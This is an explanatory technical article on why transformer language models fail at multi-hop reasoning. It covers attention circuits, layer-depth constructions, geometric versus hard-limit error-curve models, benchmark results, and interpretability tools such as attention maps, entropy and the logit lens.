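# Mechanistic Analysis of Attention When Language Models Fail at Multi-Hop Reasoning

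## What following a chain of relations asks of a transformer

Multi-hop reasoning means answering a question by following several linked relations in turn. Each step from one entity to another through a relation is a *hop*. For example, "Who is the father of Emma's father?" takes two hops, from Emma to her father Luke and from Luke to his father Paul. Luke, who answers the first hop and starts the second, is the *bridge entity*. A language model may correctly answer "Who is Emma's father?" and "Who is Luke's father?" separately but still give the wrong name for the combined question.

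Real models fail in this way. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked a range of commercial models questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right, and 96.8% of the questions that combined facts when it could write out its reasoning first. When it had to answer immediately, it did worse on two-hop questions than the older Claude Opus 4, which got 31%. If combining two facts added no difficulty, a model that reliable on single facts should score about 99%. Guessing doesn't explain the 31%, because Greenblatt built the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score under 5%.

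The gap matters for reliability because checking that a model knows the facts doesn't show that it can combine them. It also matters for oversight, because AI companies watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer, and hops completed without writing don't appear there. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with no written reasoning, could complete tasks that take a person about three minutes half the time. For the later GPT-6 Astra, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) gives a rough figure of 15 to 40 minutes.

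### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the *residual stream*. Every layer adds its output to that vector, which Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, write as

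$$h_l = h_{l-1} + f_l(h_{l-1})$$

where $h_l$ is the state after layer $l$ and $f_l$ is whatever that layer computes. Because layers add and do not overwrite, a name that layer 3 puts into the stream can still be there at layer 20, provided nothing in between has cancelled it. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run through the layers is a *single pass*, and it yields one token.

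Inside a layer, *attention heads* are the only parts that move information between positions. From the residual stream at each position a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and the softmax function turns the results into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\text{query}_i \cdot \text{key}_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(\text{query}_i \cdot \text{key}_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

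Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The weights at each position sum to 1. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds the result to position $i$. The sum stops at $i$ because each token in a language model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

Softmax exaggerates differences between scores. If three positions have scores of 4, 0 and 0 after the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the first gets about 96% of the weight, and the head effectively copies from it alone. If the scores are 4, 4 and 0, the first two positions get just under half the weight each, and the head outputs a blend of their values.

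The layer's other part is the *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately, using the same weights for each. Much of what a model recalls about the world seems to come from the MLPs. Training sets all of these matrices, and fine-tuning adjusts them afterwards. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training a small added matrix while the original weights stay frozen.

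### Three settings that are easy to confuse

A model asked about Emma's grandfather may have both facts in the prompt, have both only in its weights, or have room to write "Emma's father is Luke" before answering. Researchers often treat the first two cases, in which the model writes no reasoning, as one. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), divides reasoning into implicit, which happens wholly in the hidden states, and explicit, which the model writes out. Its discussion of implicit reasoning includes studies with facts in the prompt and studies with facts in the weights. That category is too coarse for diagnosing a failure, as Greenblatt's results show. Opus 4.5, which was so poor at joining two facts from memory, answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly, and more than 75% of four-hop ones, without writing any reasoning when the prompt contained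 a lookup table for each hop and repeated the material. Tables are an easy test, though, since exact string matching is enough to solve them.

When the relations are in the prompt, a transformer relies on attention to follow them. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a small three-layer transformer on questions of this kind and found that skipping every MLP after training barely changed its accuracy. A likely cause of failure on these questions is therefore attention to the wrong sentence, such as one about another family.

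Facts stored in the weights pose a different problem, because no token in the question "Who is the father of Emma's father?" stands for Luke, Emma's father. One layer has to produce a representation of Luke, and a later layer has to use it to retrieve his father, Paul. The retrieval may come too late, or the model may be able to retrieve the fact about Luke only from his written name and not from the internal representation. Depth cannot fully explain the failures, because outcomes differ within one model at the same number of hops. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts and found that the models could not combine two of them but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one from ordinary training.

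A model can also answer a multi-hop question correctly without following the chain. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" merely because the actress and the country appear together in its training text, without using the year at all.

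Writing the steps out changes the computation, because once the model has written "Luke", the next pass starts from that token with every layer available again. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) quantifies the difference for facts stored in the weights. In the constructions it analyses, with $N$ people and $R$ relations, answering $k$-hop questions without writing the steps requires either an MLP whose width grows like $N \cdot R$ or vectors whose length grows like $R^k \log N$. The factor $R^k$ is the number of different $k$-step relations that $R$ basic ones can form, so 16 relations and four hops give 65,536. With written steps, a single layer suffices for any number of hops, and the vector length grows only like $R \log N + k$.

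Experiments with small trained models supported this, showing near-perfect accuracy at four hops and 16 relations. But the experimenters supplied the correct intermediate steps, so the test did not cover the typical failure in written reasoning, where the model writes a wrong name and then builds on it.

### One prompt, layer by layer

In their synthetic data, Guo and colleagues reduce prompts like "Emma's father is Luke. Luke's father is Paul. The father of Emma's father is" to just the names. This example becomes "Emma Luke, Luke Paul, Emma", which is two pairs followed by a query. A transformer with three layers and one attention head per layer can solve it.

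In layer 1, the head works by position. At the second name of each pair, it copies in the first name, so the Luke of the first pair now carries the tag "Emma", and Paul carries the tag "Luke". The tag needs its own place in the vector, because simply adding the two name vectors would give the same result for Luke tagged with Emma as for Emma tagged with Luke. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a matrix moves the copied name into a separate subspace.

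Layer 2 finds the bridge entity, Luke. The query at the final position encodes Emma and best matches the key at the position tagged "Emma". The attention head puts nearly all its weight on that position and copies Luke into the residual stream at the final position.

Layer 3 repeats the operation with Luke in place of Emma. The final position now carries Luke, its query matches the position tagged "Luke", and the head copies Paul, which the output step turns into the answer. If layer 2 had fetched a name from another family, layer 3 would have followed that name to the wrong grandfather. Guo and colleagues found this sequence in their trained model. Large models have many heads per layer and read whole sentences, so we should not expect the steps to fall so neatly into consecutive layers in those models.

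### From k+1 layers to log k

Following $k$ hops in this way takes $k+1$ layers. One layer attaches the tags, and each hop needs another layer because its query is the answer to the previous hop, and a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed.

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a much faster method on strings of letters, where a hop goes from a letter to whatever followed its previous occurrence. The paper's example string, baebcabebdea, ends in a. The previous a is followed by b, and the b before that one is followed by c, so the two-hop answer is c.

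Their construction uses its first two layers to give every position in the string a pointer to the position one hop away. In layer 3, each position copies the pointer stored at the position it points to, which gives it a two-hop pointer. Layers 4 and 5 repeat this step, extending the pointers to four hops and then eight. Similarly, if everyone in a prompt starts with their father's name, one round of lookups gives them their grandfather's name, and the next gives them the name of their grandfather's grandfather. When $k$ is not a power of two, each position also keeps a partial result and includes only the jumps that add up to $k$, such as 4 and 1 for five hops. The construction uses $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, with one head in each.

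| Hops | Layers at one hop per layer | Layers with doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 16 | 17 | 6 |
| 100 | 101 | 8 |

Doubling needs fewer layers because every position extends its own pointer at the same time, whereas at one hop per layer only the final position does anything useful after layer 1. Tian and colleagues show that, under idealised rules for how information spreads, the number of steps a single pass through $L$ layers can cover also depends on the order of the facts in the prompt. It ranges from $2^{L-1}-1$ to $(3^{L-1}-1)/2$, or 15 to 40 steps for five layers. The higher figure is possible because a position in the middle of a chain can sometimes pick up its neighbours on both sides in one layer.

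These results show what some setting of the weights could compute, but the evidence is mixed on whether training finds such a setting. Sanford and colleagues' small transformers did learn doubling when trained only on the letter task, with up to 16 hops and a four-letter alphabet. Four-layer models handled up to four hops, five-layer models up to eight, and six-layer models all 16, and the attention patterns resembled the construction. Guo and colleagues' model could have used a version of doubling with the same three layers, but it learned to follow one hop per layer. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on questions of two to four hops. The number of layers required rose in proportion to the number of hops, while the training data required rose exponentially. Ordinary language models train on general text, which rewards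 a fast method for long chains far less than Sanford's letter strings did.

Doubling also requires the whole chain to be in the prompt. Luke then has his own token position, where a head can look up his father before the model has established that Luke is relevant. If the facts are only in the weights, that position does not exist, and the model can't retrieve Luke's father until it has produced Luke. The logarithmic figure therefore gives little reason for optimism about questions answered from memory.

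The number of distinct layers in a model can understate the number of sequential steps it performs. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra's "recurrent depth", in which the model runs its residual stream through some of the same layers more than once. OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited the looping. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without*, Subramani tried 24 prompts and estimated that Astra could follow roughly four to five hops with no written reasoning, compared with two to three for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one prompt, the model had to work out which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname and find the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the prompt described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream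 national capital on the Danube instead of naming it, Astra's accuracy fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. Subramani suspects that looping helps because a fact stored in an early layer becomes available again on the next pass, but accuracy scores alone cannot confirm this.

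## What error curves show and what they leave unexplained

An *error curve* plots a model's accuracy, or its error rate, against the number of hops or steps a problem requires. The problems should differ in depth and as little else as possible, so researchers usually generate them with a program. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) generated sets of facts and if-then rules and asked eight models, all using written reasoning, whether a given statement follows from them. They made 100 sets at each even-numbered depth from 0 to 22. Each set had one statement that follows and one that doesn't because the generator altered a fact needed to derive it. A separate program checked the answer key. Guessing gives 50% accuracy at any depth. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 67% at depth 20, while Claude Opus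 4.7 was close to 50% by depth 22.

Depth is hard to isolate because deeper problems are usually longer. In this test the median prompt grew from 133 to 62,000 tokens. The researchers therefore ran a second version on four open-weight models, asking questions of depth 0 to 10 about the same sets of rules, with each set about 2,600 tokens long. Accuracy fell from 86% at depth 0 to 68% at depth 10, so depth matters even when length barely changes. Length matters too, since the same models had scored 99% at depth 0 when the prompts were short.

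The unit on the horizontal axis can also mislead. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving a stack of $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. A model that got 99% of moves right would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of seven-disk puzzles and less than 1% of nine-disk puzzles. Its accuracy would fall sharply when plotted against the number of disks, even though its error rate per move stayed the same. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reported that the accuracy of early 2025 reasoning models collapsed to zero on this and similar puzzles. It also reported that the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, which a steady error rate would not explain.

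Some failures have nothing to do with reasoning and should be counted separately. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) excluded 7 of its 105 command-line tasks from GPT-6.1 Sol's total because the model's provider refused them as possible cybersecurity risks.

### A constant risk at every step

The simplest model of an error curve assumes that a model gets each step right with the same probability $p$, whatever happened before, and that a single error ruins the answer. The probability of a correct answer after $N$ steps is then $p$ multiplied by itself $N$ times:

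$$P(\text{correct at } N) = p^N$$

This is the *geometric model*. To find the number of steps at which accuracy falls to some threshold $s$, set $p^N = s$ and take logarithms, which gives $N \ln p = \ln s$. The horizon is therefore

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For $p = 0.863$, the 50% horizon is $-0.693 / -0.147$, or 4.7 steps. A model's *reach* is the longest chain it follows at a chosen accuracy, which is 80% here unless stated otherwise. For the same $p$, the reach is only 1.5 steps. Horizons grow quickly as $p$ approaches 1. Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 moves the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693.

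*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this horizon under the stated assumptions of constant, independent errors and no self-correction. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves the same decay and makes a further assumption explicit, that the final answer is right if and only if every step is. This assumption fails when a lucky guess produces the right answer despite a wrong step.

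Sinha and colleagues also tested whether $p$ stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn but had made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. The researchers scored each update separately from the run as a whole and found that updates became less accurate as the runs went on. This was partly due to the models' own mistakes, since planting wrong totals in the history made later errors more common. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not show this effect. In a test with all the words in one turn, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, which under the geometric model means about one error in 10,000 steps.

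Other researchers let the risk of error vary. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), it rises with depth, but the paper infers the rates from the overall accuracy curve instead of measuring them at each step.

In *seqBench* (2025), Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi described a maze with locked doors as a list of facts and asked models for a route through it. They could vary the number of actions, the number of keys and the amount of irrelevant information separately. They fitted accuracy with $e^{-L/L_0}$, where $L$ is the number of actions on the correct route. This is the geometric model with $p = e^{-1/L_0}$. The fitted $L_0$ ranged from 1.6 for Llama 3.2 3B (54% accuracy per action) to 85.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (98.8%).

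These figures describe a model on one version of one task. On routes of 40 to 60 actions, adding irrelevant facts to the prompt cut Gemini's success rate from over 70% to about 20%. The fit is also only approximate. With $L_0 = 85.7$, it predicts a success rate of at most 63% on routes of that length even without irrelevant facts, which is lower than the observed rate of over 70%.

### The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark

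Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, applied the geometric model to 6,000 trials. They tested five models on three kinds of task, at ten depths from 5 to 50 steps, with 40 problems for each combination. One task transforms a 3×3 grid, and another updates seven variables. The third, "social logic", adds alliances and rivalries among ten agents. Those relations are transitive, so each new one can imply others between agents that aren't part of the update.

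The geometric model fits some results well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fitted $p$ of 0.987 on the variables task gives a reach of 17 steps, and its observed accuracy was 85% at 15 steps and 68% at 20. The fit is poor for DeepSeek's model on the same task. Its fitted $p$ of 0.955 implies 79% accuracy at five steps and 40% at 20, but it scored 38% and 53%. Accumulating errors can't make accuracy rise with the number of steps, so something else must have caused many of the failures at five steps. Chapra and colleagues nevertheless report that the geometric form fits all three tasks without exception.

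All five models did poorly on social logic, failing 1,953 of 2,000 attempts in total. Claude 3.7 did best, with a fitted $p$ of 0.863, the value used in the example above.

| Steps | Fitted curve | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 35% |
| 10 | 23% | 5% |
| 15 | 11% | 0% |
| 20 | 5% | 0% |
| 25 to 50, average | 0.8% | 3.8% |

The curve is too high at every depth up to 20 because of nine correct answers at depths of 25 and more, where it predicts about two. The geometric model doesn't allow for answers that are correct by luck, so the fit can only accommodate these nine by raising $p$. Counting them as wrong lowers the best-fitting $p$ to about 0.76 and the 50% horizon to 2.6 steps. Accuracy was already 35% at the shallowest depth tested, so the data don't show where it crosses 50%, although the paper describes the 4.7-step horizon as matching the observed crossing.

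The written steps also fit $p = 0.76$ better than $p = 0.863$. In Claude's failed attempts at social logic, the first wrong step came at step 4.3 on average. With this mix of depths, the average should be about 4 if $p = 0.76$ and about 6 if $p = 0.863$.

Luck may explain the nine answers, because many correct answers in this benchmark came from faulty reasoning. A program checked each step the models wrote against the true state at that point. Of all correct answers, 14.5% followed at least one wrong step. The share was 8% for Claude on the variables task but 56% on social logic. Newer models have the same weakness. Al-Negheimish and colleagues found that at depth 22 of the rules test, GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 statements unprovable, but the summaries of its reasoning identified the altered fact in only 34 cases.

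Chapra and colleagues attribute the collapse to attention. They suggest that as the number of steps grows, the relationships of different agents blend together in the attention pattern, and that this limit comes from the architecture rather than model size. They did not measure attention weights, and they present the idea as an explanation rather than a proof.

One of their own experiments is hard to reconcile with this explanation. They tried five prompts on Claude 3.7, each on 20 social-logic problems with 15 steps. Four prompts scored zero, including the standard one and one that made the model restate every relationship after each update. The fifth, which labelled each agent's position with a numbered slot marker, solved four problems (20%). They say they cannot explain why. Some of the four correct answers may be guesses, but the other prompts produced none in 80 attempts. The architecture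 was the same throughout, so it cannot by itself account for the difference.

The benchmark's five models are also old. They date from 2024 or early 2025, and none is a *reasoning model*, meaning one trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested newer models on another problem with transitive relations, working out which variables are equivalent. On large problems, some non-reasoning models were wrong more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash about 22% of the time, while reasoning models were wrong less than 1% of the time. Social logic is more complicated, with two kinds of relation and constant updates, but these results make it unlikely that transformers in general can't handle transitive relations when they can write out their reasoning.

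### Knowing both facts and missing the answer

Tests that start at five steps reveal little about the shortest chains, where a model knows two facts but fails to combine them. Press and colleagues documented this failure in GPT-3 models in 2022 and named it the *compositionality gap*. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measures the gap as the share of questions a model gets wrong out of those where it gets both single hops right. Unlike plain accuracy, this measure does not penalise a model for facts it doesn't know.

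They found that the gap shrinks with size, from 72% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 39% in the 405-billion-parameter version. Most of the improvement came at the smaller sizes, and there was none between the 70-billion model and the instruction-tuned version of the largest. Written reasoning helped by varying amounts. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, but DeepSeek's reasoning model only reduced the gap from 41% to 31%.

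Small models still show a clear gap between single-hop and multi-hop accuracy. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three models with one to two billion parameters answered nearly every single-hop question for 20 chains, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. They typically failed by giving the bridge entity, such as answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. This error suggests that the model completed the first hop and then stopped, which a score alone would not reveal.

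A model can answer correctly once without reliably knowing a fact, so the usual measure can count shaky knowledge as a failure of composition. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore counted a question only if the model also answered consistently when they reworded each underlying fact. This stricter test lowered the measured failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model, but the rate remained high for some. Three models that knew the individual facts similarly well failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the questions that combined two facts.

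### One curve, two explanations

Even a curve that fits the geometric model perfectly does not show that errors strike at random. Suppose instead that nothing is random. Each item, say one family with questions of every depth about it, has a hard limit $D$. The model always answers correctly up to $D$ hops and never beyond. The limit differs between items, perhaps because some names are more familiar than others. Let the share of items with limit $d$ be $(1-p)p^d$, for $d = 0, 1, 2$ and so on. The model's accuracy at $N$ hops is then the share of items whose limit is at least $N$:

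$$\sum_{d=N}^{\infty} (1-p)\,p^d = (1-p)\,p^N\,(1 + p + p^2 + \dots) = (1-p)\,p^N \cdot \frac{1}{1-p} = p^N$$

A constant risk per step produces exactly this curve. With 1,000 items and $p = 0.863$, both accounts predict about 863 correct answers at one hop, 479 at five and 229 at ten. If each item yields only one answer, the two accounts predict the same distribution of results, so testing more items would not distinguish them.

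The argument doesn't depend on a geometric spread of limits. Any curve $S(N)$ that starts at 100% and never rises could come from either a risk of $1 - S(N)/S(N-1)$ at each step $N$ or a set of items in which a share $S(N)$ have limits of $N$ or more. A curve that steepens with depth therefore doesn't prove that the risk per step is growing.

Real results are ambiguous in the same way. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, tested without written reasoning, correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop ones. If each join between facts succeeded independently 60% of the time, the model would correctly answer 36% of three-hop questions, which need two joins. But the figures also fit a model that can always make two joins on 34% of items, only one on another 26%, and none on the remaining 40%.

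What might help depends on why the model fails. If an attention head sometimes picks the wrong sentence at random, running the model several times and taking the most common answer may work. If the model has run out of layers, repeated runs will mostly fail in the same way, and it needs either more sequential computation or room to write out intermediate steps.

There is good evidence that questions of equal depth differ in difficulty. Yu and colleagues found that on questions joining about four facts, Qwen3-8B failed 38.5% of those that involved stepping forward through a series of events and 93% of those that involved ranking them. These percentages are based on only 13 and 14 questions, but the difference is large.

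The errors of one late-2026 model clustered within items. *CaveBench* (2026) includes 200 questions about sequences of six physical events. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6.1 Sol got 88.4% of the individual events right. If its errors had been independent, it would have got 48% of the sequences fully correct. It got 74%, because its 139 errors fell in just 52 questions. The events are not hops, so this is only indirect evidence about chains, but it shows how far $p^N$ can be from a current model's actual accuracy.

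Research on AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, faces a similar problem. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explained agents' results by assuming a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a person. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* explained them about as well by assuming that success depends on the hardest part of the task. The two models' predictions diverge only far from the middle of the curve. For a task ten times as long as one that an agent completes half the time, the first model gives a 0.1% chance of success and the second gives 9%.

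In February 2026, Ord dropped the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a reanalysis in which the risk fell for every agent over the course of a task. This decline doesn't show that any agent becomes more reliable as it works. The individuals at highest risk tend to drop out of a population first, so the population's risk can behave quite differently from any individual's (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985, *Heterogeneity's ruses*). If half of all items carry a 5% risk at each step and half carry 40%, the average risk is 22.5% at the first step. By the fifth step, it is about 10% among the runs still going, although each item's risk is unchanged.

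### Measurements that separate the explanations

The most direct test is to run the same items repeatedly. For five-step questions with $p = 0.863$, constant risk would give every item a 48% chance of success on each run, so only 2.5% of items would be answered correctly in all five runs. Under hard limits, 48% of items would be answered correctly in all five runs and the rest would fail all five. Real models probably lie between these extremes, and the spread of success rates across items would show where. Medical statisticians face a related problem, and *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data* examines when repeated events in one patient, or events in related patients, can resolve it.

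Repeated runs are useful only if their outputs can differ. Chapra and colleagues set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens, to zero, so repeating their prompts would have mostly reproduced the same text. Ramezanali and colleagues ran each maze five times at a temperature of 1, so the outputs could differ, but their accuracy curves show only the average of the five runs.

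A model may consistently fail on an item because the wording is confusing at any depth, not because the question is too deep. A second test therefore asks about the same item at several depths, as in the shared-rules version of the Prolog test. If the model has a hard limit, its answers should switch only once from right to wrong as the questions get deeper. Under constant risk, it will often miss a three-hop question about a family and then correctly answer a five-hop question about the same family.

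The position of the first error can also help distinguish the two accounts, but only across repeated runs of the same item. A hard limit puts the first error at the same step in every run, while a constant risk scatters it. When runs are pooled over many items, a share $(1-p)p^{k-1}$ of them first go wrong at step $k$ under both accounts, so the pooled distribution can't distinguish them.

Ramezanali and colleagues found that an error at step 5 was substantially more likely in an 80-step maze than in a 20-step one. This contradicts both a fixed risk per step and a simple hard limit, since under either account a problem's total length would not affect its early steps. Their accuracy curves nevertheless look roughly exponential, as a fixed risk would predict. They suggest that models struggle to plan the whole route and so go wrong from the outset.

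*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) uses the first errors in written reasoning to start diagnosing what went wrong inside the model. This works only if the model writes down its steps. When it answers in a single pass, finding the first error requires looking at its attention weights and hidden states.

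## Reading attention weights and hidden states

In a single forward pass, a language model computes the attention weights of every head and the *hidden states*, which are the residual stream vectors after each layer. Researchers can save both without changing the computation. This requires access to the model's weights, so most of this work uses open-weight models or is done by the companies that built the models. Methods that only read these records can show what was present when a model failed, but they can't show on their own that any of it caused the failure.

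### Attention maps

An *attention map* is the grid of weights that one head produces on one prompt. Each row is a token position, and each column is a position it could copy from. For a prompt about Emma's grandfather, the last row is the most useful because the model produces its answer there. If a head in a middle layer puts 90% of that row's weight on a name from another family, that head is a good candidate for the cause of the error.

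A prompt of 100 tokens gives Meta's LLaMA 7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, more than five million attention weights, far too many to read by eye. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) kept only the last row of each attention matrix, averaged it over the heads in each layer and merged the tokens of each statement. Such shortcuts lose information. For example, a head that puts all its weight on the right sentence raises the average over 32 heads by only about three percentage points.

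A token with a large attention weight can also contribute little to the head's output, because the head multiplies the weight by a value vector that may be short. Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on the first token of the prompt, whose value has length 0.1 after the head's output matrix has transformed it, and 5% on "Luke", whose transformed value has length 4. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.09, and "Luke" contributes one of length 0.2. Softmax makes this common, because it forces the weights to sum to 1 even when nothing in the prompt is relevant. Researchers call the positions that receive the excess weight *attention sinks*.

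In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The position that produces the answer gave roughly 70–90% of its attention to the system prompt and the solved examples. In DeepSeek V3, attention to the question peaked at 15.8%, in layer 40. Ranking the parts of the prompt by attention weight would therefore have put the question well down the list.

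Comparing attention with and without added dots was more informative. When the researchers placed ten meaningless dots between the question and the answer, attention to the question in that layer fell to 3–4%, while the dots received 13%. With a hundred dots, their share was 18%. The dot positions themselves attended to the question, which suggests that information now reached the answer through them.

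### Attention entropy

*Entropy* reduces a row of the map to one number, according to how widely the head spreads its attention:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j} a_{ij} \log_2 a_{ij}$$

If a head attends equally to eight tokens, each weight is 1/8 and contributes 1/8 × 3 bits, so the entropy is 3 bits. If all the weight is on one token, the entropy is 0, even if that token is irrelevant to the question. Low entropy therefore shows only that attention is concentrated.

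Entropy can also grow with the length of the prompt alone. Suppose the correct token's score before softmax is always 4 points above that of every other token:

| Tokens in the prompt | Weight on the correct token | Entropy | Share of the maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89% | 0.8 bits | 28% |
| 100 | 36% | 5.2 bits | 78% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 9.7 bits | 98% |

The head distinguishes the correct token from any other token equally well in all three rows, but the other tokens outnumber it. Dividing the entropy by its maximum, $\log_2 n$ for $n$ tokens, doesn't remove the effect, as the last column shows. Questions with more hops usually come with longer prompts, so entropy will tend to rise as accuracy falls, even if the number of hops has no effect on attention. A correlation between entropy and accuracy therefore means little unless the prompts are equally long.

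The result also depends on how researchers line up the tokens before averaging over prompts. Hou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to find the $k$-th smallest of 16 numbers, then averaged each head's attention in two ways, by the numbers' position in the list and by their rank in size. A head that always attends to the smallest number, wherever it appears, has low entropy by size and high entropy by position. Accuracy dropped significantly when the researchers removed the 10% of heads with the lowest entropy by size, but hardly changed when they removed the 40% with the lowest entropy by position.

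### Comparing one chain with another

A better-targeted measure compares attention to the relevant chain with attention to a *distractor chain*, a chain of relations in the prompt that is irrelevant to the question. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, used short programs in which lines such as "B = K" and "D = B" lead back to a word, with several such chains mixed together. They took a line's attention to an earlier line of its own chain and subtracted its attention to the corresponding line of another chain. A head that gives these two lines 10% and 1% of its attention scores 9 points, while a head that gives them 30% and 28% scores only 2, although it attends more to the relevant chain. The subtraction cancels biases that affect both chains equally, such as one towards recent lines, and attention to sinks is not counted for either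 chain.

Choosing the best head also inflates its score. Even if none of 1,000 heads distinguished the two chains, the highest score would typically be about three standard errors above zero. Jin and colleagues therefore chose heads on half of the programs and scored them on the other half, where the score of a head chosen by luck should fall back towards zero. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, before any fine-tuning, only attention to the *parent line*, the one that defines the variable a line refers to, consistently distinguished the chains. This measure does not show what the head copied from that line.

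### MechanisticProbe

Hou and colleagues' *MechanisticProbe* was an early attempt to recover a whole line of reasoning from attention. It represents the correct reasoning as a tree, with the statements needed for the answer at the bottom and later steps at higher levels. One classifier uses simplified attention weights to predict whether a statement is needed, and another uses them to predict its level in the tree. Both base their predictions on the most similar labelled examples, so they have little capacity to learn the task themselves.

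Even an untrained network's attention can give something away, so the researchers compared each result with that of a transformer with random weights:

$$\text{score} = \frac{F_{\text{trained}} - F_{\text{random}}}{1 - F_{\text{random}}}$$

$F$ is the classifier's F1, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1. If $F$ is 0.8 for the trained model and 0.6 for the random one, the score is 0.5.

For the versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the number task, with $k$ from 1 to 8, the scores were 0.77 to 0.94 for finding the needed numbers and 0.88 to 0.98 for their levels. Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 could not do the task, and neither score exceeded 0.26. The needed numbers became identifiable in the lowest layers and the answer only from about layer 10 of 12, which is consistent with the model working in two stages.

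The scores tracked LLaMA 7B's answers less closely. On ProofWriter, a test of whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, the score for finding the needed statements fell from 0.45 with four statements in the prompt to 0.09 with 24, while accuracy fell only from 95% to 86%. The model may have selected the statements in a way that averaging over heads hid, or it may have answered without them. On school science questions, the same score was 0.97, but the model got only 56% of the answers right. MechanisticProbe also needs to be given the correct reasoning steps, so it can only test for reasoning that researchers already expect.

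### The logit lens

Attention weights show where information came from, but not what it was. The *logit lens* decodes a hidden state by passing it straight to the model's output step, as though the remaining layers did not exist:

$$\text{lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(h_l))$$

Here $\text{norm}$ rescales the vector, and $W_U$, the *unembedding matrix*, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. In the three-layer transformer that solves the Emma question, a clean reading at the final position would show Luke as the most probable token after layer 2 and Paul after layer 3. If the answer is wrong but Luke is the most probable token after layer 2, the second hop probably failed. A name from another family after layer 2 would suggest that the first hop failed.

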